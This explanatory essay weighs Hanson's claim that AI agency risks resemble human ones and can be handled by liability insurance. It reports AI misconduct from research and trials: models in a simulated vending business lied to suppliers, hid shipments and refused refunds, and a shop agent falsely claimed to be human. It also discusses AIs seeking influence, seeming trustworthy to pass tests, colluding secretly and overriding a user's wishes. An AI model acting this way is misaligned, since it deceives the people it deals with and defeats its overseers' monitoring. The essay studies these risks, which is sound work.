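# Whether AI risks resemble the risks from human agents, and whether liability insurance can manage them

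## The argument and the legal terms it uses

In writing on artificial intelligence, loss of control means that a system, or the managers who run it, stop answering to the people entitled to direct them. This problem is older than computers. Managers ignore shareholders, generals turn on governments, and drivers lose control of cars and hit pedestrians. Societies manage these risks through rival firms and rival armies, boards and auditors, courts that make people pay for the harm they do, and insurers who make sure the money is available. One long-running dispute about AI is over how far those arrangements will still work once AIs manage firms, fight wars and drive cars.

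In *Why not wait on AI risk?*, posted on his blog *Overcoming Bias* on 23 June 2022, the economist Robin Hanson argued that outsiders need not worry much more about an AI taking over a firm or an army than about people doing so. He also argued that liability insurance is enough to deal with runaway AI cars and planes, and that planning how to control AIs long before anyone has seen them at work is a poor use of resources. Hanson, who teaches at George Mason University, has for years doubted the more alarming forecasts about AI, often in debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known proponent of the view that advanced AI will kill everyone.

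### The premises

Set out as steps, the argument goes like this:

1. People mostly help and harm one another through roles, such as employer and employee, supplier and customer, citizen and politician, or one army and another. As AIs take over these roles, they will mostly help and harm people through them too.
2. Competition limits the harm that anyone can do in a role. A landlord can squeeze a tenant only until the tenant moves out, and every army has to reckon with the other armies. AI does not weaken this check, because a clever AI will face other clever AIs and people will have AI advisers.
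3. Owners and governments already live with the risk of coups, in which the management of a firm or an army stops responding to them. The usual precautions mostly suffice, and a coup in one firm is little threat to the firm next door. An outsider has no strong reason to fear it more when the usurper is an AI.
4. Some losses of control do hurt bystanders, as when a car or a plane crashes. Bystanders can worry much less once the owner has shown that he is liable for their losses and has the insurance to pay.
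5. Detailed knowledge of how a system does its job has usually been the key to controlling it, and money invested today will pay for more analysis later. So it makes sense to wait.

Hanson illustrates the coup premise with a taxi firm that hires an AI to do its scheduling. If the AI stops sending cars to where passengers are waiting, the firm quickly notices and replaces it. He admits that the case gets harder when the AI runs the whole firm and ignores its investors, or runs an army and ignores its government. Investors and governments could cut off some supplies, but the AI might do substantial damage before the cutoff stopped it. Hanson accepts that an AI coup could be very bad, and claims only that people should fear it about as much as they fear a human coup.

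Hanson's argument is conditional on a scenario in which AI spreads as energy and transport technologies did, with many suppliers offering similar systems at similar prices, abilities rising gradually and no faster than customers can put them to use, and people dealing with most problems as they arise. Halfway through the post, he repeated that everything up to that point assumed this scenario. The exception he took most seriously is lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes in a few large jumps instead of many small steps. The extreme case is the scenario he and Yudkowsky call "foom", in which one AI improves itself so fast that it suddenly overtakes everyone else. Hanson thought this would need a breakthrough out of line with the history of innovation, and of computing in particular.

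### What depends on what

A reader can reject one of these premises and accept others, and treating them as a single claim causes much confusion in the debate.

The comparison between AI coups and human coups depends on the premises about roles and competition. It fails under foom, since a system that has overtaken everyone has no competitors. It could also fail under gradual progress, if AIs that nominally compete sided with one another against people. Hanson attributed to Yudkowsky the claim that all AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems able to do the whole range of mental work) would coordinate and merge into one, and he dismissed it in a parenthesis as quite implausible. The claim deserved a fuller response, because the competition premise depends on AIs not siding with one another as much as it depends on gradual progress.

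The argument has a smaller gap where it moves from firms to armies. When Hanson wrote that we see little spillover from such failures, his example was firms. You try to keep yours under control, I try to keep mine, and your failure does not especially threaten me. He added armies in the next paragraph without arguing that the same is true of them. They may well belong there, but people have always had reason to worry about a neighbour's army, whoever commands it.

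The liability premise requires much less. It needs a working court, an injurer whom the victim can identify, and enough money to cover the loss. It would hold for delivery vans even if the comparison with human agents failed for armies. Hanson listed cars, planes and nuclear power plants as things whose loss of control worries bystanders, but when he then called liability insurance a sufficient answer for AI, he named only cars and planes.

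The argument for waiting is separate from the claim that AI risks resemble human ones. Three years earlier, Hanson had written *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* in reply to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. They were debating the agency problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to act in your interest when you cannot see all they do. Hanson denied that economists have found the problem to be worse with smarter agents. He added that even if it proved unusually severe with AIs, this would not justify trying to solve it so far ahead of knowing the details. So showing that AIs make worse agents than people is not enough to show that anyone should have started early. Someone might also agree that an AI coup is no worse than a human one and still want to begin now, because the safeguards against both take decades to build.

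Foom is the only possibility that would defeat all of the argument's premises at once. No rivals could hold the AI back, no court could collect damages, and there would be no later stage at which to spend the money saved. Hanson therefore ended the post by asking why AI should be so much lumpier than earlier technologies and, if it is not, why AI risk is a priority now. The first question is fair, but the second assumes that the argument's other premises hold.

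### From 2019 to 2023

The argument took its present form over about four years. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies the future course of AI, Hanson relied almost entirely on timing. He thought human-level AI was at least a century away, perhaps several, and said that the world would know more and have more to spend later. He still wanted some people to work on the subject and thought about a hundred researchers would be enough. He objected more to how much attention it took up among people who think about the future.

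Liability and insurance do not come up in the interview, but Hanson does describe the idea that later allowed for them. He said that each car crash is fairly small and local and does not kill many people, so people can wait for actual crashes before deciding what to do about them. He thought that most things that go wrong in the world are of this sort, and that the big question about AI was what fraction of its problems would be different. Liability law relies on much the same pattern, since it works best on harms that are frequent enough for people to learn from and small enough for somebody to pay for.

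By June 2022, the argument included coups, bystanders and insurance, but no longer included a forecast measured in centuries. Instead, *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* says that AI made up less than 5% of the economy and had a long way to go, and that none of the machine learning systems of the day seemed remotely inclined to mount a coup. Both observations are about 2022, and the argument is out of date if they no longer hold.

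Hanson published *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* in Quillette in April 2023. Ten thousand people had signed a Future of Life Institute petition for a six-month moratorium on AI research progress, and Yudkowsky had called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide shutdown. Hanson replied that the most likely future "looks like lawful capitalism", in which many organisations supply many AIs, and law and competition push them to make those AIs behave well. When an AI goes wrong, he argued, the organisation that made it and its customers suffer most of the harm, so they have good reason to test and monitor it. He compared the worst failures to military coups, or to managers stealing from a firm's owners.

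He then wrote that where such failures might hurt outsiders more than the organisations responsible, we should plausibly extend liability law to cover them, and maybe require the relevant actors to hold enough liability insurance. In 2022 insurance had seemed sufficient to him, but by 2023 he allowed that the law might have gaps. A legislature would have to close any such gaps before an accident for the victim to benefit. Hanson went further in *Foom Liability*, also from 2023, where he sketched a special regime for the scenario he thinks least likely, with damages that rise the closer an accident came to catastrophe.

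The Quillette essay also explains most clearly why an AI without human morals might still behave. Hanson wrote that economists think it is mainly threats of legal punishment and social disapproval, rather than altruism, that keep people from theft and revolution, and he expected those threats to remain effective. Lawyers have disputed this. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that human-level AIs will by default pursue goals that humans do not want, that the resulting strategic competition could end in catastrophic violence, and that existing law is unequipped to deal with it. If they are right, the trouble starts before the question of how large an insurance policy should be, because Hanson's "lawful capitalism" assumes that the law can constrain the AI or at least its owner.

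### The legal terms, in one car accident

Suppose a driver has worn brakes. Over a year there is a 1% chance that she will fail to stop in time and injure a cyclist, who would lose $100,000 in medical bills and wages. A brake service costs $200 and halves the chance. On average the service prevents $500 of harm, well above its price. But if the driver never has to pay for the cyclist's injuries, she saves $200 by skipping it. The cyclist's expected loss is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the activity that causes it.

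A government can deal with this in two ways. It can set rules beforehand, such as speed limits, driving tests and a yearly brake inspection, and punish drivers who break them whether or not they hit anyone. Or it can let the driver make her own choices and legally require her to pay for harm after it happens, which is called ex post liability. The payment that covers the cyclist's loss, here $100,000, is called compensation. Most countries do both with cars. Liability appeals to someone who thinks like Hanson because nobody in authority has to know in advance how brakes fail. The driver has to think about that herself, since she will have to pay for the harm.

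The law has two main versions of that duty. Under negligence, the driver pays for harm she caused only if she took less than reasonable care. Under strict liability, she pays however careful she was. The table shows her expected yearly cost, including the price of the service, assuming a court would consider skipping it careless.

| Rule | Skips the brake service | Pays for the brake service |
|---|---|---|
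| No liability | $0 | $200 |
| Negligence | $1,000 | $200 |
| Strict liability | $1,000 | $700 |
| Strict liability, but she owns only $20,000 | $200 | $300 |

Negligence and strict liability both make the service the cheaper choice, but when an accident happens anyway, the cyclist bears the loss under negligence and the driver pays under strict liability. Only negligence requires a court to decide what a careful driver would have done, which is manageable for brakes because courts have seen many cars. According to *Foom Liability*, this is why the law holds car accidents to a negligence standard and applies strict liability to unfamiliar things such as dynamite and pet tigers, for which the right amount of care is hard to judge. Hanson put the dangers of self-improving AI in this second category.

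Compensation alone can be too weak a deterrent. If a driver does $100,000 of harm in each crash but cyclists trace her after only one crash in four, she pays on average for only a quarter of the harm she does. A court can make up the difference with punitive damages, which are money awarded on top of compensation to punish or deter. Here, that would take an extra $300,000 each time she is traced. Hanson likewise wants punitive damages because some harms will never lead to a penalty, so the penalties that are imposed have to be larger.

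The last row of the table shows another weakness. A driver who owns $20,000 cannot lose more than that, however badly she hurts someone, so skipping the service is again cheaper for her. Lawyers call her judgment-proof, meaning that she cannot pay the full damages she might owe, so the prospect of owing them does not fully deter her. Liability insurance pays what the insured owes to others they have harmed, and Hanson would require it wherever the harm could exceed the wealth of those responsible. With $100,000 of cover, the cyclist gets paid, but whether the driver gets her brakes serviced depends on the insurer. If the insurer can check the brakes and charges about $500 less to drivers who have had the work done, she will have it done. If it charges everyone the same, she has less reason to take care than if she had to pay the damages herself, an effect economists call moral hazard.

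Hanson is confident about AI cars largely because nothing in this example depends on who or what is steering. Insurers are less sure that the arrangement carries over to AI. When the host of an EconoFact (2026) podcast asked Josephine Wolff, a scholar of technology policy, whether trucking companies' current liability insurance could also work for self-driving trucks, she called it "a huge question right now in the insurance industry", because AI is going to affect almost every kind of risk it covers.

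## Whether handing work to an AI is like handing it to a person

Hanson's comparison of AI coups with human coups holds only if the methods owners and governments use to control managers and generals would work about as well on AIs. Economists have studied those methods since the 1970s as ways to address the agency problem.

### What it costs to rely on someone

Economists call the person who delegates work the principal and the person who does it the agent. When the agent's aims differ from hers, the principal has four main remedies. She can pay him more when things go well, monitor him, dismiss him, or take him to court if he cheats her. In court he may lose money, lose his licence or be sent to prison.

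These remedies cost something even when they work. Suppose the owner of a shop hires a manager. If he works hard, the chance of a good year is 80%, and if he coasts it is 60%. Hard work costs him the equivalent of $10,000 in effort. The owner cannot see the effort, only whether the year was good, so she offers a bonus B for good years. The manager will work hard if

0.8B − $10,000 ≥ 0.6B

so the bonus has to be at least $50,000. At that figure he collects $40,000 a year on average for effort that he values at $10,000. Economists call the other $30,000 an agency rent, the extra that an agent earns because the principal cannot see everything he does. If she could see him working, she could pay him $10,000 to do it and the rent would disappear. It would also shrink if equally good managers were bidding against him for the job.

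This calculation does not depend on how clever the manager is. He is perfectly rational in the usual models, and he still gets only $30,000.

### Christiano and Hanson in 2019

In March 2019 Christiano published *What failure looks like*, which describes a scenario in which people lose control of the future without any single AI suddenly overtaking the rest. In the first part, machine learning makes measurable goals far easier to reach than unmeasurable ones. For example, trial and error can show a campaign which messages get Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't help Bob decide whether he should. A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints may end up suppressing them. People get richer for a while, and they may never all agree that things have gone wrong.

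The second part is about AIs that seek influence. Developers keep whatever performs well in training, and an AI that sought influence would perform well because doing so would help it gain influence. Such systems would make themselves useful and look harmless for as long as they depended on people. Then, during a war or a serious cyberattack, so many might fail or defect at once that people could not recover. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems, but he found it very plausible that it would by default.

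Hanson replied the next month in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. He read Christiano as predicting that smarter agents would take so much more in agency rents that hiring them would leave people disastrously worse off. Hanson found it more plausible that rents and losses grow in proportion to the work, so that a principal who gets twice the value also loses about twice as much. He gave the example of a twelve-year-old monarch who needs help to run the kingdom, and suspected that the child would be better off with cleverer ministers. He put the burden of proof on anyone who thought that AI was a radically different case.

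*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020) quotes a reply in which Christiano denied that he had predicted unusually high rents. He thought AI would probably still make people richer in absolute terms. But ordinary rents would make AIs collectively richer too, and people, who had been the only powerful party on the planet, would have a competitor they might one day come into conflict with. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off unless the two countries fight. Hanson told AI Impacts that the denial baffled him because he had thought agency failure was the whole point. He said that if Christiano was worried about the redistribution of wealth, any large social change could cause that.

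Carlier and Davidson thought Hanson's interpretation reasonable, and the phrase "for a while" does suggest that people will later stop getting richer. But the clarified version escapes his objection. An agency rent measures what an agent gains from the job, not what the agent does with those gains afterwards. In Carlier and Davidson's example, an agent spends her earnings on a gun and later shoots the principal. The shooting isn't a rent in any model of pay and effort, and a coup is the same kind of loss.

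The first half of Christiano's story has a different weakness, which the researcher Ben Garfinkel pointed out to Carlier and Davidson. Since the industrial revolution, people have relied increasingly on imperfect measures of what they want and pursued them harder and harder, yet life has kept getting better. Christiano needs to explain why AI would reverse that trend, and he argues that people will eventually be unable to understand the system well enough to correct the measures.

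### What economists have and have not modelled

Hanson may well be right that economists have not found smarter agents to be more of a problem, but this is weak evidence if they have rarely studied agents who are smarter than their principals. Carlier and Davidson searched the literature, asked several contract theorists, and found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. Economists who drop the assumption of perfect rationality usually drop it for the agent, because they are interested in cases such as firms exploiting their customers' mistakes. They have paid little attention to cases such as a manager outwitting the firm's owner.

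Most models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. Suppose the shop manager is clever enough to discover that, for $2,000 worth of trouble, he can fake the accounts and make any year look good. Hard work is worth $30,000 to him and fraud is worth $48,000, so the bonus meant to make him work hard now gives him a reason to cheat instead. The owner would have written a different contract if she had known about this option. Daniel Garrett, a microeconomist whom Carlier and Davidson consulted, told them that such a model is easy to write and that its conclusion follows immediately, which may be why economists give it little attention. He warned against reading the literature as proof that such things cannot happen.

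Hanson claimed that smarter agents are no worse "all else equal", but all else is rarely equal, because a smarter agent knows more tricks. *Governing AI Agents*, a law review article by Kolt (2026), cites a supporting experimental finding by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt. When designers gave artificial agents a goal that only approximated what they wanted, more capable agents often scored higher on the stated goal and lower on the real one than less capable agents. This finding counts against Hanson's claim more than anything in the economics does, although it compares AIs only with other AIs, not with people.

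The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong answered Hanson's imaginary child monarch with real ones in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019). Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to the uncle who was supposed to protect him. Athitayawong, a ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator deposed him. Armstrong argued that economists mostly study places where strong institutions punish the worst betrayals, so Hanson's argument depends entirely on institutions or rivals being able to punish AIs in the same way. One commenter fairly objected that a list of deposed children proves little unless child rulers lose their thrones more often than adult rulers do, but Armstrong's point about institutions does not depend on the list.

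Carlier and Davidson were less worried about enforcement. They wrote that people would promptly notice if they could not hold AIs to their agreements, and would stop using them. This seems too optimistic. Plenty of employers put up with a bit of theft, and a commenter on their post pointed out that people might go on using AIs that cheated them a little, as long as the benefits were larger. The commenter added that this could still end in disaster.

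So the agency literature gives no reason to expect losses to grow drastically as agents get smarter, but hardly any reason to expect that they won't when the agent is much smarter than the principal. Hanson puts the burden of proof on critics who claim that the AI case is different, but he bears the same burden when he claims that it is similar enough for the old results to apply.

### The remedies, applied to an AI

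It is more useful to ask whether the remedies would work. Kolt reviews incentives, monitoring and enforcement, and concludes that they have no simple equivalents for AI agents, by which he means systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement.

Of the methods used to manage human agents, incentives work least well on AI. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that robots "don't necessarily care about money". A developer could build an AI that cared about its own bank balance, but it would have a reason to favour itself over its employer, which is the conflict that bonuses are meant to solve. An AI that valued its liberty might fear prison, but it would also have a reason to resist anyone who tried to switch it off.

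However, the shop owner largely benefits if her manager has no interest in money, because she can save the $50,000 bonus. Self-interest is the main cause of agency problems among people, but Kolt describes the evidence that current AI agents are self-interested as limited, though growing. He thinks the problem with AI is often incompetence, as when a customer service agent meets an unfamiliar case and gives wrong information about company policy. Better testing might fix that kind of error, but a bonus would not.

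Legal sanctions have to reach the AI through somebody else. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) gives the legal definition of agency, which starts with one person consenting to have another act for her under her control. The standard American summary of that law, which Kolt cites, allows only people and bodies with legal rights and duties to be agents. An AI that orders stock for the shop is therefore an agent in the economic sense but not the legal one. This matters less than it might seem. Corporations can't be imprisoned either, but they still respond to fines because people own and run them.

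An AI agent may serve people other than its user. *AI Agents are not ready* contrasts the textbook case, in which one agent owes one principal undivided loyalty, with an AI agent that has a model trainer, a host and a developer behind it. The trainer could change how the agent works overnight, which is not usually a worry with the school that trained a human bookkeeper. Kolt notes that profit-seeking companies build the most advanced agents, and that an agent might use its user's confidential information for marketing or to train new models. An agent that did this might be obeying the company instead of its user.

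An AI compares best with a person in how closely it can be monitored, though monitoring it also raises some of the hardest problems. Unlike with a human bookkeeper, an employer can record everything an AI does, test it on thousands of invented jobs before giving it a real one, and rerun a job to find out what went wrong. The trainer can then change the model. If the agency problem is that the employer can't see what the agent does, these are large advantages, and Hanson could make more of them.

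But a complete record helps only if someone can read it in time. In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that people lack the information to step in before the action is complete. Kolt adds that AI agents working at superhuman speed and scale will be costly to monitor, and that it is odd to rely on people to check systems built to outperform them. The owner can't rely on asking the agent either. Kolt writes that it is an open scientific question whether AI agents accurately report what they "know", and he cites work by Turpin and colleagues on language models whose stated reasoning does not match what produced their answers. People also make up reasons after the fact, but their colleagues have had a lifetime of practice at recognizing when others do this.

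An AI system can also pass a test by only seeming trustworthy. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano warned that if people give more influence to systems that seem nice and straightforward, seeming that way becomes the best strategy for gaining influence. An employee on probation has the same incentive, but the employer has some idea of what the employee might be hiding because she has spent her life among people, and she has no comparable experience with AI systems.

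Hanson's taxi firm can dismiss a bad AI scheduler quickly, without a notice period or severance pay. Kolt sees two exceptions: AIs whose removal would cause large losses because so much depends on them, and AIs able to resist a shutdown. Even when an AI is easy to remove, replacing it with another copy of the same model brings back the same faults, whereas a shop that sacks a dishonest cashier will probably hire an honest one next.

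### Copies that fail together

Hanson assumes that competing AIs keep one another in check. This protects people only if an AI that advises them can notice what another AI gets wrong or conceals.

Suppose three auditors check a set of accounts, and each has a 10% chance of missing a fraud. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If they are copies of one AI model with the same instructions, they may all miss the same frauds, so the chance is close to 10% and the second and third auditors barely reduce it.

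Real cases will fall in between, but even partial overlap makes it much more likely that all three auditors miss the fraud. Suppose half of each auditor's 10% chance of missing it comes from a blind spot that all three share, and the rest comes from independent mistakes. There is then a 5% chance that they all miss the fraud because of the blind spot, and independent mistakes add only about 0.01 percentage points. The combined failure rate is about fifty times as high as it would be with fully independent auditors. Hiring a hundred more auditors with the same blind spot would not bring it below 5%.

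One company's model can work for millions of customers at once, so they can all be exposed to the same blind spots. People share blind spots too, especially when they went to the same schools or use the same software, but no two accountants are copies of each other. Buying from different companies helps only to the extent that their models differ. Kolt cites work by Zou and colleagues on attacks that transfer from one language model to another, which suggests that separately built models can share some weaknesses. He calls AI monitoring promising but potentially perilous, because the monitors carry the same risks as the agents they watch, and because people who trust the monitors will hand over more work. Christiano made a similar point about his influence-seeking systems. If these systems can outthink people, people will need automated defences against them, and the pressure that produced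 the systems will also act on the defences.

Copying also has advantages, one of which supports Hanson. Carlier and Davidson observe that AIs are easier to copy than skilled workers, so competition between AI agents may be fiercer and their rents lower. They quote a finding that a principal who could hold an auction among otherwise identical agents would choose the one with the smallest incentive problem. This works only if the bidders differ in honesty, so an auction among copies can lower the price but can't select a more loyal agent.

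In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson's list of what makes agency problems harder includes agents who are more unique and agents who can coordinate more easily. Copies of an AI aren't unique, which helps the principal, but she is worse off if they find it very easy to coordinate, as they may. Copying also makes faults easier to fix, because once a trainer has corrected a fault, every copy can have the correction, while a firm with a thousand careless employees has to retrain them one by one.

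AI losses would therefore follow a different pattern from human ones. A thousand human managers will produce fraud and error at a fairly steady rate, while a thousand copies of an AI may produce less in an ordinary year and then go wrong in the same week. That is a problem for insurers, and a worse one for anyone relying on one copy to catch another's mistakes. In Christiano's worst case, a shock pushes automated systems into conditions they never met in training, and their failures worsen the shock, causing more of them to fail. This can happen without any conspiracy among the systems. Hanson can therefore be right that AIs will not merge into one and still be overconfident about how well they will check each other.

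### Collusion and disloyalty in experiments

Collusion is a separate danger from shared mistakes because it involves AIs acting together. Kolt warns that agents working for rival online shops may learn to collude on prices, and cites experiments with language models by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer. Pricing agents that keep prices high benefit the shops they work for and harm customers. Such behaviour counts against Hanson's premise that competition limits harm to outsiders, but it does not show AIs siding with each other against their owners. Human managers fix prices too, so a fair test of Hanson's comparison of AIs with people would need people in the same market, with the same information and chances to communicate.

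AI agents that concealed things from their owner would be more worrying. Kolt raises this possibility for agents that create other agents to help them, citing a paper by Motwani and colleagues on secret collusion among AI agents. The common law generally lets a human agent appoint a subagent only if the principal appears to consent, or in an emergency when the agent cannot reach the principal. AutoGPT, an early AI agent, could already create its own helpers. An owner who has agreed to one agent may therefore end up with several whose dealings with each other she cannot follow.

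Disloyalty to an employer is easier to isolate. A commenter on Hanson's post pointed to *Of Models and Tin-Men*, a 2023 paper in which Phelps and Ranson gave two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a simple online shopping task. The experiment set up a conflict with the wishes of the person the models were shopping for, and both models overrode those wishes. GPT-3.5 adjusted its behaviour more subtly when the experimenters changed who knew what, while the newer GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to the values from its training.

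These models are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of how often a current system would do the same. But it does show a kind of disloyalty that is missing from the shop example. The manager in that example cheats for money, whereas GPT-4 was following its earlier training, which makes it more like an employee who won't break the rules of his profession whatever his boss says. That can be good or bad for the employer, and it can protect outsiders from her. A comparison between two models also doesn't show whether AIs are worse than people, and human shopping assistants have been known to buy what they think the customer ought to want.

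### Are the critics afraid of strangers?

Hanson thinks critics fear AI agents so much more than human ones because they "other" the AIs. In his view, hearing that AIs may become very different from us and very capable, perhaps quickly, sets off a general fear of difference. He wrote that "hate" and "intolerance" are not overly strong words for this attitude, and that the best single explanation he has for why people disagree about AI risk is how much they "other" AIs.

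Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, takes seriously the accusation that fearing future AIs more than future humans is prejudice in favour of one's own group, though he rejects most of it. As he reconstructs the argument, people fear AIs more because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill, steal and overthrow governments, and to have values that would make the future worthless. On this argument, both expectations are false, so the extra fear must be prejudice.

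Carlsmith says everything depends on the second step. Some differences justify fear. If Bob likes murdering people and is about to gain a lot of power, nobody needs to apologise for wanting to stop him. Carlsmith adds that Yudkowsky and others like him are generally happy to care about AI welfare and do not mind that AI minds run on silicon.

Hanson supports the second step partly by arguing that future humans will be stranger than people suppose. Values have changed enormously since ancient Greece, mostly through competition and economic change rather than reflection, and he expects them to keep changing with or without AI. He asks what right we have to fix our successors' values if we would have resented Greek attempts to fix ours. Carlsmith admits that this makes him uncomfortable, but he points out that almost anyone is glad to have been given their own values rather than others, so our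 gratitude is a poor test. If the values of future people really would horrify us even after full reflection, the natural conclusion is that we should try harder to influence those values, which is no reason to worry less about AI.

Commenters on Carlsmith's essay raised another part of Hanson's case, that people who "other" a group tend to imagine its members are all alike and all on the same side. One commenter wrote that clever people could in principle gang up on everyone else, but don't because they have different interests and do not think of themselves as a group. AIs might be equally divided, which is a good reason to doubt stories in which they all unite automatically. The analogy is weaker for copies of one model, which have far more in common than clever people do, though copies that work for rival firms may still have opposite instructions.

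Hanson's other reason for the second step is that AIs will turn out fairly similar to us, because they will do jobs made for humans under the same laws and social pressures. Carlsmith thinks this argument moves too fast. An AI trained to do a person's job need not have anything like that person's values, just as an actor can play a policeman convincingly without having a policeman's values. Carlsmith also objects that Hanson assumes the law will still protect people once AIs hold most of the hard power. They disagree more about this than about anything to do with prejudice. Threats of punishment keep a selfish manager honest because someone else controls the police, and they would keep a selfish AI honest for as long as someone else controlled the police.

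## AI-run firms and harm to outsiders

The taxi scheduler in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* is easy to correct because the firm that uses it loses money when it fails. But suppose the scheduler discovers that it can win more fares by ordering a rival's cars under false names and cancelling at the last minute. The rival's drivers lose working time, while the first firm earns more. Its owner might be appalled if he knew, but he has no reason to investigate because his accounts show only higher earnings.

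People have done this without AI. In January 2014 the taxi app Gett accused Uber's New York staff of ordering and cancelling more than a hundred Gett cars, and Uber apologised. So the example isn't evidence that AI schedulers are worse than human ones. But whether the scheduler is a person or an AI, owners have much less reason to correct a failure that only costs other people money.

In Hanson's harder case, an AI chief executive stops answering to investors. The investors would suffer first, since the AI might pay them nothing, spend the firm's money on its own projects, and run the firm on cash reserves after they cut off new funds. Suppliers might hardly notice as long as the firm kept paying its bills. Hanson therefore thinks a coup in one firm is little threat to others. If he is right, outsiders have little reason to worry about AI coups, even if they are common. But if coups do seriously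 threaten other firms, each firm's precautions will be too weak, because owners will buy only as much protection as their own losses justify.

### AI shopkeepers

AIs have run only tiny businesses in public trials. In 2025 Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a shop in its San Francisco office, with help from Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents. The model, which they named Claudius, at one point claimed to be human. It sold tungsten cubes far below cost and lost money, and Anthropic wrote that it "would not hire Claudius".

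Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a more successful second phase. Anthropic switched to newer models, let Claudius see what it had paid for its stock, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the shop opened branches in New York and London.

Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss, called Seymour Cash, that was supposed to stop it from being so generous. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the AI boss approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. Anthropic suspected that the shop had started making money despite the AI boss. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same blind spots, as auditors copied from one model would.

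The nearest thing to a coup began during a vote on what to call the AI boss. A customer on the staff persuaded Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted for one particular name. Claudius then confused the naming vote with an election and announced that an employee called Mihir was now the actual chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to take the business back. An owner can lose control of an AI that doesn't want power if it believes whatever people tell it, though discussions of AI coups usually assume that the AI wants power.

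Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) recounts how the experiment grew into AI-run stores and cafés within about a year of the first vending machine. The best known is Andon Market, a San Francisco gift shop that opened in April 2026 under a Claude-based agent called Luna. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that just over $60,000 was left after five months, with revenue of about $20,000 and a similar AI bill. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* says the shop was already down $62,000 after four months. These figures can't both be right, since the shop would have had to gain more in its fifth month than its total revenue since opening. One of the outlets probably confused the money left with the money lost, but in either case Andon Labs bore the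 loss.

Luna's employees were more exposed to harm than its suppliers or customers. Luna posted one worker's salary in a public channel, according to Entrepreneur, and approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) raised the question of unequal hourly wages. etailment reports that Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law.

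People were heavily involved when Luna eventually dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, according to the Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. Andon Labs told it to look the policy up and asked whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and the lab's human staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

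In a similar experiment by Andon Labs, an agent called Mona, which used Google's Gemini, ran a café in Stockholm. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that by May the café had sold $5,700 of food and drink and spent more than $16,000. Mona had ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. According to later figures in ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*, the café had spent about $38,000 and earned $9,000 in revenue when Andon Labs moved it to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which cut back the orders.

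This case closely resembles Hanson's taxi firm. The owner could see the failure, paid for it, and replaced the AI. But Andon Labs watches its agents unusually closely because that is the purpose of the experiment. It also formally employs everyone in the San Francisco shop and guarantees their wages. "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," the company says in a statement that SFist quotes. Luna's staff are protected from its decisions mainly because a human-run firm would pay them anyway. A shop owner who used an AI manager to save money would probably read fewer of its messages and might promise workers less.

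Even the newest systems still need this kind of help. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met its standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). To run a large company against its investors' wishes, an AI would have to be much better at the job than Luna.

### Profit at a supplier's expense

Simulations give a better idea of where AI-run firms are heading and how AIs treat the people they do business with. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, haggles by email, sets prices and handles customers' refund requests. Under its instructions, only its final bank balance counts. As of September 2026, the leading model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged $15,515. Grok 4.3 had averaged $35, and its successor,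 Grok 4.7, averaged $10,537.

Several of the profitable models cheated. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure available or its reasoning shows that it invented the number. By that standard, all three models lied to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 once took the prices its previous distributor had charged, lowered them by about a fifth, and told a new supplier that it had paid the lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes and refused most customer refunds.

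These models followed their instructions to maximise a bank balance, partly by harming suppliers and customers. They had not seized control from their owners. Hanson discusses the danger of an AI that ignores its owner, which leaves out an AI that serves its owner well while harming others. He does mention in Quillette that competition sometimes leads firms to cheat customers in ways the customers can't see, but he calls such cases rare.

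It is less clear how much dishonesty increases profits. etailment reports that Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, has pointed to tests in which more ruthless models earned more. But GPT-6 Astra, which Andon Labs says never lied, made more money than any of the three models that did. The simulated suppliers also can't sue, so the test omits one of the main reasons a real firm might forbid such tactics.

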